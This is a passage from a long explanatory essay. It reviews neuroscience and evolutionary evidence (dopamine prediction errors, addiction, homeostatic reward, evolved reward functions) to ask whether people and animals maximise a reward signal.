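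"Pursuing reward" could therefore mean pursuing pleasure, or pursuing whatever excites the system behind "wanting". If Heath's patient with narcolepsy was after pleasure, it is odd that he kept pressing a button that so often left him impatient and anxious. "Wanting" explains this better, because each burst of current could make the button more attractive whether or not he enjoyed it. On this explanation, he was drawn to the button itself rather than aiming at an internal signal, as someone might keep reaching into a bowl of crisps they have stopped enjoying. The same may be true of Olds's rats. In 1962, *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* reported that every rat that started eating when the current came on would also work hard for that current. It is hard to see why a rat would seek out something like hunger, unless the current increases its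 "wanting" of the lever as well as of food.

Pleasure probably explains part of the behaviour too, since B-19 reported plenty of it and the woman with the thalamic electrode called the sensations erotic. But frequent pressing is weaker evidence for psychological hedonism than it appears.

### Why drug users go on

In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, repeated use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to the drug and to anything associated with it, such as a street corner or a syringe. The change can last for years. "Wanting" grows while liking stays the same or falls, which is why some people feel intense urges for a drug they no longer expect to enjoy and sincerely wish to give up. An older explanation was that users begin for the pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, but Robinson and Berridge point out that nicotine gives little pleasure, that cocaine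 causes only weak withdrawal, and that many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended.

Robinson and Berridge are assessing their own theory, and other researchers give more weight to withdrawal or poor self-control. Two papers from 2026 show that the debate is still open. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* examines whether the theory covers heroin and similar drugs. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* calls the theory useful but incomplete because it leaves out whatever normally restrains strong motivation.

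Most people who try a drug do not become addicted. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994), in *Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants*, used interviews with about 8,100 Americans aged 15 to 54. Among those who had ever used each drug, these shares had at some time been dependent on it:

| Drug | Users who became dependent |
|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% |
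| Heroin | 23% |
| Cocaine | 17% |
| Alcohol | 15% |
| Cannabis | 9% |

The survey is old, and it missed many of the worst affected because it reached people in households. Robinson and Berridge give a higher range for heroin, 25–40%. They add that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop without help by their thirties or forties.

People who try heroin are also an unusual group, since most people never seek it out. But people who refuse a drug they have never tried, like people who refuse Nozick's machine, choose without having felt the reward. Patients prescribed opioids are more informative, because they are exposed to the drug without having sought it out. Robinson and Berridge report that under 4% of people prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Medical doses differ from street use, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that some exposure to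 direct reward doesn't usually lead people to organise their lives around it.

### When rats can choose company

Olds's rats had little to do in their boxes except press the pedal. Venniro and colleagues (2018), in *Volitional Social Interaction Prevents Drug Addiction in Rat Models*, gave rats an alternative by training them to press one lever for heroin or methamphetamine and another to open a door to a second rat. When the rats had to choose, they overwhelmingly preferred the other rat, even if they scored high on measures of addiction. The preference weakened if the experimenters delayed the meeting or punished the rat for choosing it.

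So direct access to reward doesn't automatically beat everything else. But meeting another rat presumably triggers the reward signal too, perhaps more strongly than the drug did, in which case a reward maximiser would choose it. The effect of delay fits this explanation. The experiment would count against reward maximisation only if rats still chose company after the reward from it had been blocked.

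The psychiatrist George Ainslie defends a reward-based account of people who resist their addictions. In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (2024), he argues that the same process selects addictive and ordinary choices, and that addiction differs only in being a temporary preference. One cause is that people discount the future steeply at first and then more gently. A common formula for this is:

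present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)

Suppose that k is 1 per day, that taking a drug is worth 10, and that staying sober brings a benefit worth 30 five days after the chance to take the drug. Ten days before that chance, the drug is worth 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.9, and sobriety is worth 30 ÷ 16, or about 1.9, so the person resolves to stay sober. When the chance comes, the drug is worth 10 and sobriety is worth 30 ÷ 6, or 5, so they take the drug. Someone who discounted every day by the same percentage would never change their mind like this.

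Ainslie's account fits the woman who gave up her stimulator and then demanded it back. It also means that an addicted person's wish to quit may be a wish for more reward later. But the formula works equally well whatever the 30 stands for. A father who gives up drinking for his daughter may be looking forward to a happier life, or he may want her to be safe even though he expects to be miserable for years.

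## Dopamine as a teaching signal, from 1997 to today

Recordings of dopamine cells during ordinary learning, without drugs or electrical stimulation acting on the reward circuitry, suggest that dopamine mostly corrects the brain's expectations. If so, it would be strange for people to be trying to maximise dopamine.

### A light, a lever and a drop of juice

Dopamine cells lie in the midbrain and send long fibres to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single dopamine cells in awake monkeys with the temporal-difference rule.

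In one task, a monkey had to touch a lever when a light came on, and then got a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the dopamine cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells' firing fell well below its usual rate at the moment the juice would have come. Nothing else happened at that moment, which was more than a second after the light, so the monkey's brain must have been keeping time.

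The pattern matches the reward prediction error. In this table the juice is worth 1, and a trained monkey gives the light a value of 1:

| Event | r + V(next state) − V(state) | Error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | 1 + 0 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Juice arrives after the light, as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 | No change |
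| Juice fails to arrive after the light | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 | Dip |

The light goes on causing a burst because the monkey can't tell when it will come on.

The cells stopped responding to the juice after training, although it presumably tasted as good as before, which suggests that dopamine is not pleasure. The burst was also much the same for juice and for a small piece of apple, so it did not indicate which reward had arrived. Between 55% and 80% of the cells behaved this way.

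### An odd thing to maximise

An animal that wanted large positive prediction errors would benefit from forgetting what it had learned about food, because a meal produces a bigger error when the animal doesn't expect it. If every good thing arrived exactly when the animal expected it, it would get no dopamine bursts. People enjoy pleasant surprises, but few would choose to forget their friends so that meeting them again would be a surprise.

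For a single choice, however, following dopamine and following reward lead to the same action. Schultz and colleagues suggested that animals could take the actions that go with a rise in dopamine and avoid those that go with a fall. Suppose a rat at a junction in a maze expects 5 units of reward, and the left path turns out to be worth 6 and the right path 3. The prediction errors are +1 and −2. Subtracting 5 from both options doesn't change which is better, so the rat can use the errors to choose well without wanting them for their own sake.

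The formula also needs a value for r, the reward itself. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, the dopamine cells receive information about r from elsewhere in the brain. Someone who believes that people maximise the reward signal should probably mean this input, and the dopamine recordings reveal little about it.

### Adding an error by hand

The recordings show that dopamine correlates with prediction errors, but not that it causes learning. *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning* (Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether it does, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a sound brings sugar water, and a lamp then starts flashing along with the sound, the rat learns little about the lamp. The sugar arrives as expected, so there is no error to learn from.

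The experimenters used optogenetics to make rats' dopamine cells fire. A light-sensitive protein in the cells made them respond to laser light from a fibre in the brain. The rats first learned that a sound meant sugar, then had four days of the sound and the lamp together. In one group, the laser made the dopamine cells fire each time the sugar arrived. A second group got the same laser pulses between trials. A third group got the pulses with the sugar, but their cells lacked the light-sensitive protein.

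The next day, the experimenters showed the rats the lamp alone. Those whose dopamine cells had fired along with the sugar spent more time at the sugar port than either other group. The difference was clear on the first test trial but weaker over all three. In a further experiment, the sugar stopped coming after the sound, and the laser made the dopamine cells fire when the sugar should have arrived. These rats kept visiting the port for longer than the others, and still did so the next day without the laser.

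Steinberg and colleagues also tested whether the laser pulses made the sugar more attractive. They paired the pulses with one of two flavoured drinks that the rats liked equally, and the rats did not come to prefer that flavour. But rats would poke their noses into a hole to get the pulses alone. The pulses could therefore teach a rat what to do without making it like a drink better, which fits the separation of "wanting" from liking.

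A laser or a drug can also produce a prediction error that learning does not remove. *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards* (Pascoli, Python and colleagues, 2026) measured dopamine in mice working for a fatty drink, cocaine or laser stimulation of their own dopamine cells. As the mice learned, dopamine bursts appeared at the cue for each reward. The burst when the fatty drink arrived disappeared, as it had for the monkeys' juice, but the burst when cocaine or stimulation arrived did not.

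If the error in the cheese example had stayed at 1 however much the mouse expected, the value of the sound would have risen to 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and so on without limit. Some theories of addiction rely on errors that persist like this, though Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, note that these theories are much disputed. When Pascoli and colleagues let the mice choose, some took only the natural reward, so not all of them behaved as if cocaine or stimulation had unlimited value.

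### Looking back from the reward

According to Dudhabhate and Costa, the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably among the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Researchers disagree about whether prediction errors are the right explanation.

Under the temporal-difference rule, animals learn to predict what will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed instead that when something important happens, such as the arrival of food, an animal searches its memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. In their account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

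The central calculation, set out by Floeder, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, is a subtraction:

backward association = memory of the cue when rewards arrive − memory of the cue at all times

As a rough example, suppose a mouse has recently heard the sound 90% of the times sugar arrives, and at 20% of moments in general. The association is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the experimenter then doubles the number of sugar drops by adding ones with no sound before them, the first figure falls to about 0.45 or a little higher, and the association to about 0.25. The sound still predicts sugar as reliably as before, but a given drop of sugar is now much less likely to have followed a sound.

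Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests in which the two theories made different predictions. They measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, the part of the striatum where the evidence for prediction errors was strongest. These are four of the tests:

| What happened to the mice | Prediction-error account | What the mice's dopamine or behaviour did |
|---|---|---|
| Mice new to experiments got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average | The response to sugar shrinks slightly as they come to expect it | The response grew in every mouse |
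| Sugar stopped following a sound | The response to the sound fades as the mice stop licking in anticipation | The response was still there well after they stopped licking |
| Sugar still followed the sound, but extra sugar came at other times | No change, if the mice learn only from the period between sound and sugar | The response fell, and faster than when sugar stopped |
| Two cues came before the sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the sugar | The mice do not learn | Every mouse learned |

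The growing response to sugar is especially hard to explain as a prediction error, because the first reward should be the most surprising. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they weren't slowly discovering that they liked sugar.

The predictions in the middle column depend on the experimenter's guess about which situations the mouse tells apart, including stretches of empty waiting. Jeong and colleagues acknowledged that the theory might fit their results under a different guess, but added that if any guess is allowed, no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

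Qian and colleagues (2025) defended prediction errors in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They also gave mice extra rewards between trials. Dopamine responses to the original cue fell when the extra rewards came without warning, as in the experiment by Jeong and colleagues, but not when another cue announced them. The backward-looking theory has trouble explaining this difference, because many rewards arrived without the original cue in both cases. A temporal-difference model that also assigned value to the waiting time could explain both results. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) uses temporal-difference learning to model the same kind of experiment.

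Two other papers from 2026 support the backward-looking theory. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026), cue A stopped bringing a reward while cue B still brought one. On the backward-looking theory, each reward that arrives without A weakens the memory that A leads to reward. Suppressing dopamine after B's rewards should therefore protect that memory, and it did. A simple forward-looking learner would not revise its estimate of A during a trial with B.

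*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. This offsets having fewer rewards in the same time, so the total training time needed stayed the same even when the number of rewards varied 20-fold. Six widely spaced rewards in an hour would then teach about as much as 120 closely spaced ones. The standard rule has a fixed learning rate. Someone could make the rate depend on spacing, but that dependence doesn't follow from the rule.

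The dispute is unresolved, but neither account gives much support to the idea that people maximise dopamine. On one account dopamine is a correction to a prediction, and on the other it marks events whose causes are worth finding out, so it isn't a running total of how well life is going under either account.

### Learning to repeat yourself

Some dopamine signals seem to teach without any reference to reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go to a port on one side when they heard mainly low tones and on the other side when they heard mainly high ones. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum, its rear part, rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and hardly responded to the reward. Making the reward larger or smaller than the mouse expected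 had no significant effect on this signal.

Greenstreet and colleagues concluded that this signal is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. For example, if a mouse has turned left after a low tone half the time, a left turn gives an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left 90% of the time, the error is only 0.1. Consistent with this, the dopamine response shrank as the mice learned the task. It grew again when the experimenters replaced one of the sounds with white noise, even though the movement was familiar.

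The researchers also triggered dopamine release in this region with a laser as mice turned to one side. Over the session, the mice became more likely to choose that side. But they neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received the stimulation, so the stimulation seems to have strengthened a habit without being rewarding.

In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, a learner with only this signal could not learn the task because it kept repeating its own random choices. With ordinary reward prediction errors added, the model learned faster than it did from reward errors alone. Reward first made the right action common, and repetition then strengthened it. They also cite evidence that associations in the corresponding region of the primate brain can last more than 100 days without reinforcement.

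This could explain why someone keeps taking the old route to work after moving office. They aren't taking it for the reward, and may not have been rewarded for it in months. It might also explain some of why Mill's miser keeps saving money he will never spend, though a habit of saving isn't the same as a love of money. Still, the habit began with actions the person took because they were rewarding, so reward may remain part of its history.

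Dopamine seems to teach animals about more than reward, even in the regions best known for reward prediction errors. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) let rats learn that one neutral cue followed another, with no reward involved. Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens tracked errors in predicting these cues and, later on, errors in predicting reward. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) triggered dopamine while rats were learning which events went together. The dopamine led the rats to learn what followed each cue, whether a reward or another neutral cue, but it did not give the cues value.

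These results make the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues harder to interpret. Their rats might have learned that the lamp itself was good, or they might have learned that it meant sugar and gone to the port because they wanted sugar. The second kind of learning is more flexible, because the lamp's appeal can change as soon as the appeal of sugar does.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) give a clear example of this flexibility in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is a different Robinson from Berridge's co-author on addiction.) They taught rats that when one metal lever appeared, a solution about as salty as the Dead Sea would squirt into their mouths. The rats hated it and learned to move away from the lever. Another lever appeared before sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled that one.

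The experimenters then gave the rats drugs that drained their sodium. The rats had never been short of salt before. When the salt lever next appeared, they went straight to it and nibbled and gnawed it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They received no salt during this test, so they could not have learned from tasting it that it would now taste good.

The temporal-difference learner from the mouse example would fail this test. If many squirts of horrible salt had lowered the lever's value to −1, the value would still be −1 on the morning of the test, and the learner would avoid the lever until it had tasted salt again and found it pleasant. Counting sodium shortage as part of the situation wouldn't help, because the rats had never experienced that situation and so would have no stored value for it.

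So the rats must have remembered what the lever led to, and worked out how attractive the lever was when they saw it. An innate mechanism must also have made salt appealing when their sodium was low, because experience had taught them only that salt was disgusting. The reward function therefore depends on the state of the body as well as on what is in the mouth. Other experiments suggest that dopamine responses can also change without new learning. Dudhabhate and Costa cite a finding that devaluing a particular reward immediately reduces the dopamine response to it.

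The lesson for human values is that wanting something doesn't require having been rewarded for it. The rats wanted the lever even though it had only ever been followed by something unpleasant. This counts against the idea that an animal's values are simply a record of past rewards, but it doesn't refute the view that animals maximise reward. Salt would have been rewarding for these rats, so an animal that predicted reward well would also have gone to the lever. The experiment doesn't show whether the rats were after the salt itself or the reward it would bring.

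### When enough is enough

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a rule for rewards that depend on the body's state. The body has set points, such as a normal temperature or a normal level of water. Reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to them:

reward = distance from the set point before − distance from the set point after

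Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a study of simulated agents with rewards of this kind, measures the distance by squaring the size of each need. Using the same measure, suppose that a person is 3 units short of water and that each glass supplies 1 unit:

| Glass | Distance before | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3² = 9 | 2² = 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2² = 4 | 1² = 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1² = 1 | 0 | 1 |
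| 4 | 0 | 1² = 1 (too much water) | −1 |

The glasses are identical, but each is less rewarding than the one before, and the fourth is unpleasant. The rule also fits the change in the rats' taste for salt. A dose that puts a healthy rat 1 unit over its set point has a reward of −1, but the same dose has a reward of 5 for a rat that is 3 units short. The rule doesn't explain how the rats knew to approach the lever before tasting anything.

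The rewards for the first three glasses add up to 9, the distance at the start. In the sum of rewards over any period, the distance after each step cancels the distance before the next, so only the first and last distances remain. The total can therefore never be more than the starting distance. Metoyer proves that this limit holds whatever the agent does, even if later rewards count for less.

People can't avoid the limit by getting thirsty on purpose. If someone at their set point sweats off 3 units of water, they lose 9 units of reward, and drinking only restores those 9 units. Yet some people skip lunch to enjoy a feast, which suggests that the pleasure of eating comes from more than returning to a set point.

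Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising reward under their rule is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A perfect maximiser would drink until it was no longer thirsty, then have no reason to drink more until it was thirsty again. So a person who stops eating when full may be maximising reward, and moderation is not evidence against the view that people maximise reward.

On this account, Olds's rat could press a lever for 26 hours because the electrode current did nothing to satisfy a bodily need. Drugs may escape the limit in a similar way. It is unclear how far the rule extends beyond the body. Water, salt and warmth have fairly clear set points, but it is hard to say what they would be for knowledge, money or justice. If these things are rewarding, a different rule may apply.

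### Is there a single number?

In the textbook picture, all learning and choice aim to maximise one number. Some evidence does suggest that the brain puts different amounts of reward on a common scale. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* (2014) compares two gambles on juice. One gave a monkey 0.5 or 0.8 ml with equal chances, and the other 0.1 or 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml, but the monkeys' choices implied that they valued the riskier gamble more. When the researchers fed the dopamine responses into a temporal-difference model, it also learned a higher value for that gamble. The dopamine responses therefore reflected how much the monkeys valued the juice, not just its volume.

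But these gambles all used juice, and an animal has many needs at once. Schultz and colleagues warned in 1997 that an animal learning from one number might go to food when it was thirsty, because it couldn't tell from the number which kind of reward it had received. They expected other brain systems to supply the details. Researchers have since found dopamine cells that respond to movements, threats or a change in a reward's flavour that makes it no better or worse. Dudhabhate and Costa write that several groups now propose that different dopamine cells serve several value functions in parallel. They think researchers will either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or abandon it.

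The evidence establishes that brains learn from signals much like those in reinforcement learning, and that artificially triggering dopamine can change what an animal learns. Nobody has found a single signal that all of an animal's behaviour serves to increase, let alone all of a person's. People might still choose as if they had one overall measure of reward. But anyone making the stronger claim that people want the reward signal now needs to specify which signal they mean.

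## Why evolution built rewards instead of a desire for offspring

Natural selection produced the mechanism that makes salt appealing to a rat short of sodium. Animals have a collection of narrow drives, such as hunger, lust and attachment to their young, though it might seem simpler for selection to have made them want offspring and work out how to have them.

### Taste buds in a world of ice cream

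In a 1992 essay, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called individual organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An *adaptation-executer* acts on motives that promoted reproduction in its ancestors, without aiming at reproduction. In a passage quoted by LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, Tooby and Cosmides explain that selection cannot adjust an individual animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only make some genes more common than others over many generations. If human taste worked to maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

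Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the idea in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry, which makes the animal want more of what it has just eaten. Fifty thousand years ago, this led people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. The same taste buds now lead people to ice cream in countries where extra calories do harm. Yudkowsky compares taste buds to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't change shape to fit a flat-head screw. The screwdriver's purpose exists only in its designer's mind, and natural selection has no mind in which a purpose could exist.

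People can satisfy old drives in new ways. *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of opening a fridge to eat a slice of Swiss cheese. The hunger comes from evolution, but the person worked out how to satisfy it.

Lust and parental love once made a desire for offspring largely unnecessary. A couple who enjoyed sex and loved the babies that followed would leave descendants whether or not they had wanted any beforehand. Contraception lets people have sex without having babies. Ainslie points out that it can increase people's welfare while reducing their number of children, and he calls the connection between welfare and evolutionary success "purely historic". Selection can slowly correct such mismatches. Ainslie suggests that a gene that makes alcohol less attractive in some populations may be a correction in progress.

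Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that people don't effectively maximise their genetic fitness. But in a 2022 exchange with Turner, he wrote that people seem to have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. He is probably right about many people, and this desire is much closer to fitness than a taste for ice cream is. But it seems to be a desire for a thriving family more than for copies of one's genes. Adoptive parents love their children, and few men make donating sperm a priority, though it could give them many genetic children.

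### Searching for the best reward

A reward for offspring alone would also be hard to learn from. An animal might receive it only a few times in its life, long after the meals and escapes that had kept it alive to breed. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, used computer simulations to find out which rewards would work better. They defined the best reward function like this:

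best reward function = the r that gives the highest average F(h)

Here r is a candidate reward function, h is the history of an agent's whole life, and F is a rule that gives h a fitness score. The average covers all the environments the agent might face. The agent learns only from r and never receives the fitness score.

In the first experiment, the agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. One corner had food and another had water, and these locations stayed fixed during each simulated life but changed from one life to the next. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one time step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so the effect lasted about ten steps on average.

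Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, which gave different numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one did best:

| State of the agent | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The obvious alternative is a reward that depends only on whether the agent has just eaten, since only eating adds to fitness. Many of the other reward functions beat the best one of this kind throughout lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every one that beat it gave a hungry agent less reward when it was also thirsty. Fitness peaked when this penalty for thirst was 0.04, as it is in the table (−0.01 − (−0.05) = 0.04), and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded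 this so heavily that the agent didn't eat often enough.

With unlimited time, the learning rule in these experiments finds the best behaviour for whatever reward the agent receives, so an agent rewarded only for eating should eventually learn to drink. But first it would have to drink by chance, reach the food before its thirst returned, and eat. It would then have to repeat this sequence until value had spread back from the meal to the drink, as it spread from the cheese to the sound and the light. A small penalty for thirst makes drinking worthwhile immediately.

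The reward function thus contains information that the agent would otherwise have to learn. Water was necessary for eating in every simulated world, so the search could build that fact into the reward. The position of the water varied, so each agent had to learn it for itself.

The second experiment produced something like play. The grid now had two boxes, and a closed box always contained food. The food escaped soon after the agent opened the box, so the agent had to eat it on the next step. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, and nothing the agent did in that time could increase its fitness.

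The best of 54,000 reward functions for this version made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was half open, at −0.01 instead of −0.05. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives learning to open empty boxes, so they could get the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best reward based only on eating had to start learning then that boxes were worth opening.

The best reward therefore depends on the learner as well as the world. An agent that could work out that it must drink before it can eat would have less need for a thirst penalty. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this effect "mitigation" because well-chosen rewards can partly make up for an agent's limited computing power.

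The results refute the idea that the best reward for an animal must be fitness itself. But these worlds are tiny, and the researchers could test every reward function on their list, which natural selection cannot do. The results also don't show what the human reward function contains or whether it is close to the best possible.

### Would a selfish parent be reliable?

Sober and Wilson, who thought Butler had failed to refute psychological hedonism, offered an evolutionary argument against it. Human children need years of care, so selection must have shaped the desires that lead parents to provide it. Parents might want their children to do well for the children's own sake. Or they might ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, and help their children because a suffering child makes them feel bad. They could also have both motives. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that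 direct concern would be harder to evolve or use more energy than the selfish motive. They argued that it would be more reliable, so selection would probably have favoured it, alone or alongside the selfish motive.

Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, examined Sober and Wilson's reasons for thinking that selfish motives would make parental care less reliable. One was that a selfish parent will help only if the child's trouble distresses the parent, and this link might sometimes fail. The pleasure of seeing one's children do well must also exceed the pleasure of chocolate ice cream or a head massage, and Sober and Wilson thought that arranging this might take "tricky engineering".

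Stich replied that selection has solved the same problem elsewhere. A tiger on the path has to cause much more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. In principle, people could have had a direct desire to protect themselves whenever they believed they were in danger, without needing to feel afraid. Selection produced fear anyway, so it might also have produced feelings that make parents look after their children.

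Sober and Wilson also argued that two motives are more reliable than one. If concern for the child and the wish to avoid distress each independently led a parent to help 90% of the time, at least one of them would do so 99% of the time. But a backup also has disadvantages, as Stich points out, and evolution doesn't always provide one, since people have only one heart and one liver.

Their best argument is that a selfish parent's desire to help depends on a belief such as "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", which experience or a bad argument could destroy. A selfish parent who spends the night comforting a baby and feels worse by morning has evidence that helping doesn't bring relief. After enough such nights, the desire to help should fade. A parent who cares about the baby directly doesn't need the belief in order to want to help. Stich accepts that this is a serious difficulty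 for hedonism.

Stich replies that the selfish parent's belief that helping will make them feel better might be what he calls a *sub-doxastic state* rather than an ordinary belief. Such states guide thought much as beliefs do, but they hardly respond to evidence, and people usually can't notice them in themselves. The rules of grammar may be an example, since someone can be completely mistaken about the grammar of their own language and still speak it perfectly well. If the belief about helping were just as unresponsive to evidence, the selfish parent would go on helping even after many nights when it didn't make them feel better. That parent would be as reliable as one who cares directly, so selection wouldn't favour the one who cares directly on grounds of reliability. Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson haven't ruled out the possibility that parents are selfish.

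He is right about that, but his selfish parent is strange. Suppose this parent could take a pill that removed all distress about a suffering child. Because of the stubborn state, they would still expect neglecting the child to feel terrible, so they would help anyway. This parent would not make decisions about the child as a reward optimiser would.

Studies of toddlers provide some evidence that people are inclined to help from an early age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by the psychologists Warneken and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds crossed a room to pick up a clothes peg an adult had dropped, even if they had to leave a new toy. Nobody rewarded them for it. There is also some evidence that rewarding children for helping weakens their own motivation to help. However, the children may have earned smiles and praise for helping at home, so the experiments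 don't show that the desire to help is innate.

### Can genes refer to a friend's happiness?

Sober, Wilson and Stich assume that selection could have given parents a desire for their child's welfare. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, doubts that genes can specify such desires directly. People learn concepts such as death, status or a friend's happiness during their lives. These concepts probably form in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which Turner thinks starts out more or less random. If so, the cells that come to represent a friend's happiness will differ from person to person, so genes can't build a circuit that connects those cells to reward.

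However, genes can connect reward to the senses, because the nerves from the eye reach the brain at predictable places. For example, Turner thinks genes could build a crude detector for cute faces that triggers the reward signal. On this view, innate rewards respond to fairly simple events, and a person's concern for a friend's happiness must come from learning.

One objection is that human brains develop in similar ways, so the concept of a person may usually end up in roughly the same place. Turner replies that the brains of people who are blind from birth are organised very differently. A circuit that detected the concept only in its usual place would miss it in a blind person, who would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. This counts against a circuit that depends on location, but Turner admits there might be other ways to detect a concept. He put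 the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at about 4%, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, called the argument "partially right, partially confused" in a comment on Turner's essay. Organisms were finding food, avoiding danger and reproducing long before any of them had a cortex, so genes were already building circuits that kept the body in good condition. In Kulveit's account, the newer parts of the brain receive signals from these older circuits and learn to predict them. Genes then only have to make hunger a state to avoid, and the animal learns which things are food.

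The rats that suddenly wanted salt fit this account well. Their genes couldn't have specified anything about a metal lever, but an evolutionarily old bodily signal made the rats value it.

Fear may work in a similar way. According to a later review of Turner's essay, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the body's fear response, and people learn to plan around such states. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked for evidence that genes gain access to abstract concepts this way.

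Bodily signals explain hunger and fear better than they explain friendship, because the body can detect low sodium but has no obvious way to detect that a friend is unhappy. Even a commenter who found much of Kulveit's account convincing did not see how it would make love for family easier to specify.

Another commenter suggested that a crude innate detector could train a better one. For example, a newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother, and then learns to recognise her. The detector doesn't need to represent "mother" as long as it picks her out at the right moment, but it fails if the gosling sees a person first. Human attachment might begin similarly, with a simple response to a face or a voice, although researchers have since proposed more elaborate innate social rewards.

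### Substitutes for natural selection

Enough crude triggers might also add up to something sophisticated. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) develops this idea using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term for such mechanisms, *vicarious selectors*. They stand in for natural selection by rejecting a bad action before it can kill the animal. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that could have poisoned it.

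These substitutes can mislead an animal, since some poisonous fruit tastes sweet. But lineages that repeatedly make the same serious mistake tend to die out, and Heylighen argues that evolution has gradually added mechanisms that correct the earlier ones. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, but an animal that can recognise a thorny bush and imagine stepping into it can avoid the pain. In people, the later mechanisms include learned associations, beliefs and social norms.

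Heylighen probably goes too far in claiming that these mechanisms never combine their outputs into a single measure of value. An animal that is both hungry and thirsty has to compare food with water, and the monkeys' dopamine responses did seem to represent different amounts of juice on a single scale. But he offers a plausible reason why human motives are so varied. If selection kept adding corrections, we would expect a collection of partly conflicting drives rather than a single drive to reproduce. The corrections also lag behind changes in the environment, as the appeal of ice cream shows.

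### Rewards that worked in practice

Natural selection acted on reward circuits only as parts of whole animals. Those animals learned imperfectly during short lives, in places where the things that triggered reward usually helped them reproduce. A circuit that worked under those conditions could spread, even if it would have failed in an animal that tried to maximise the reward signal. For example, a reward for looking at babies' faces could make parents more attentive, as long as the babies they saw were mostly their own. A parent who understood this circuit and wanted to maximise the reward might look at photographs of babies while their own baby cried.

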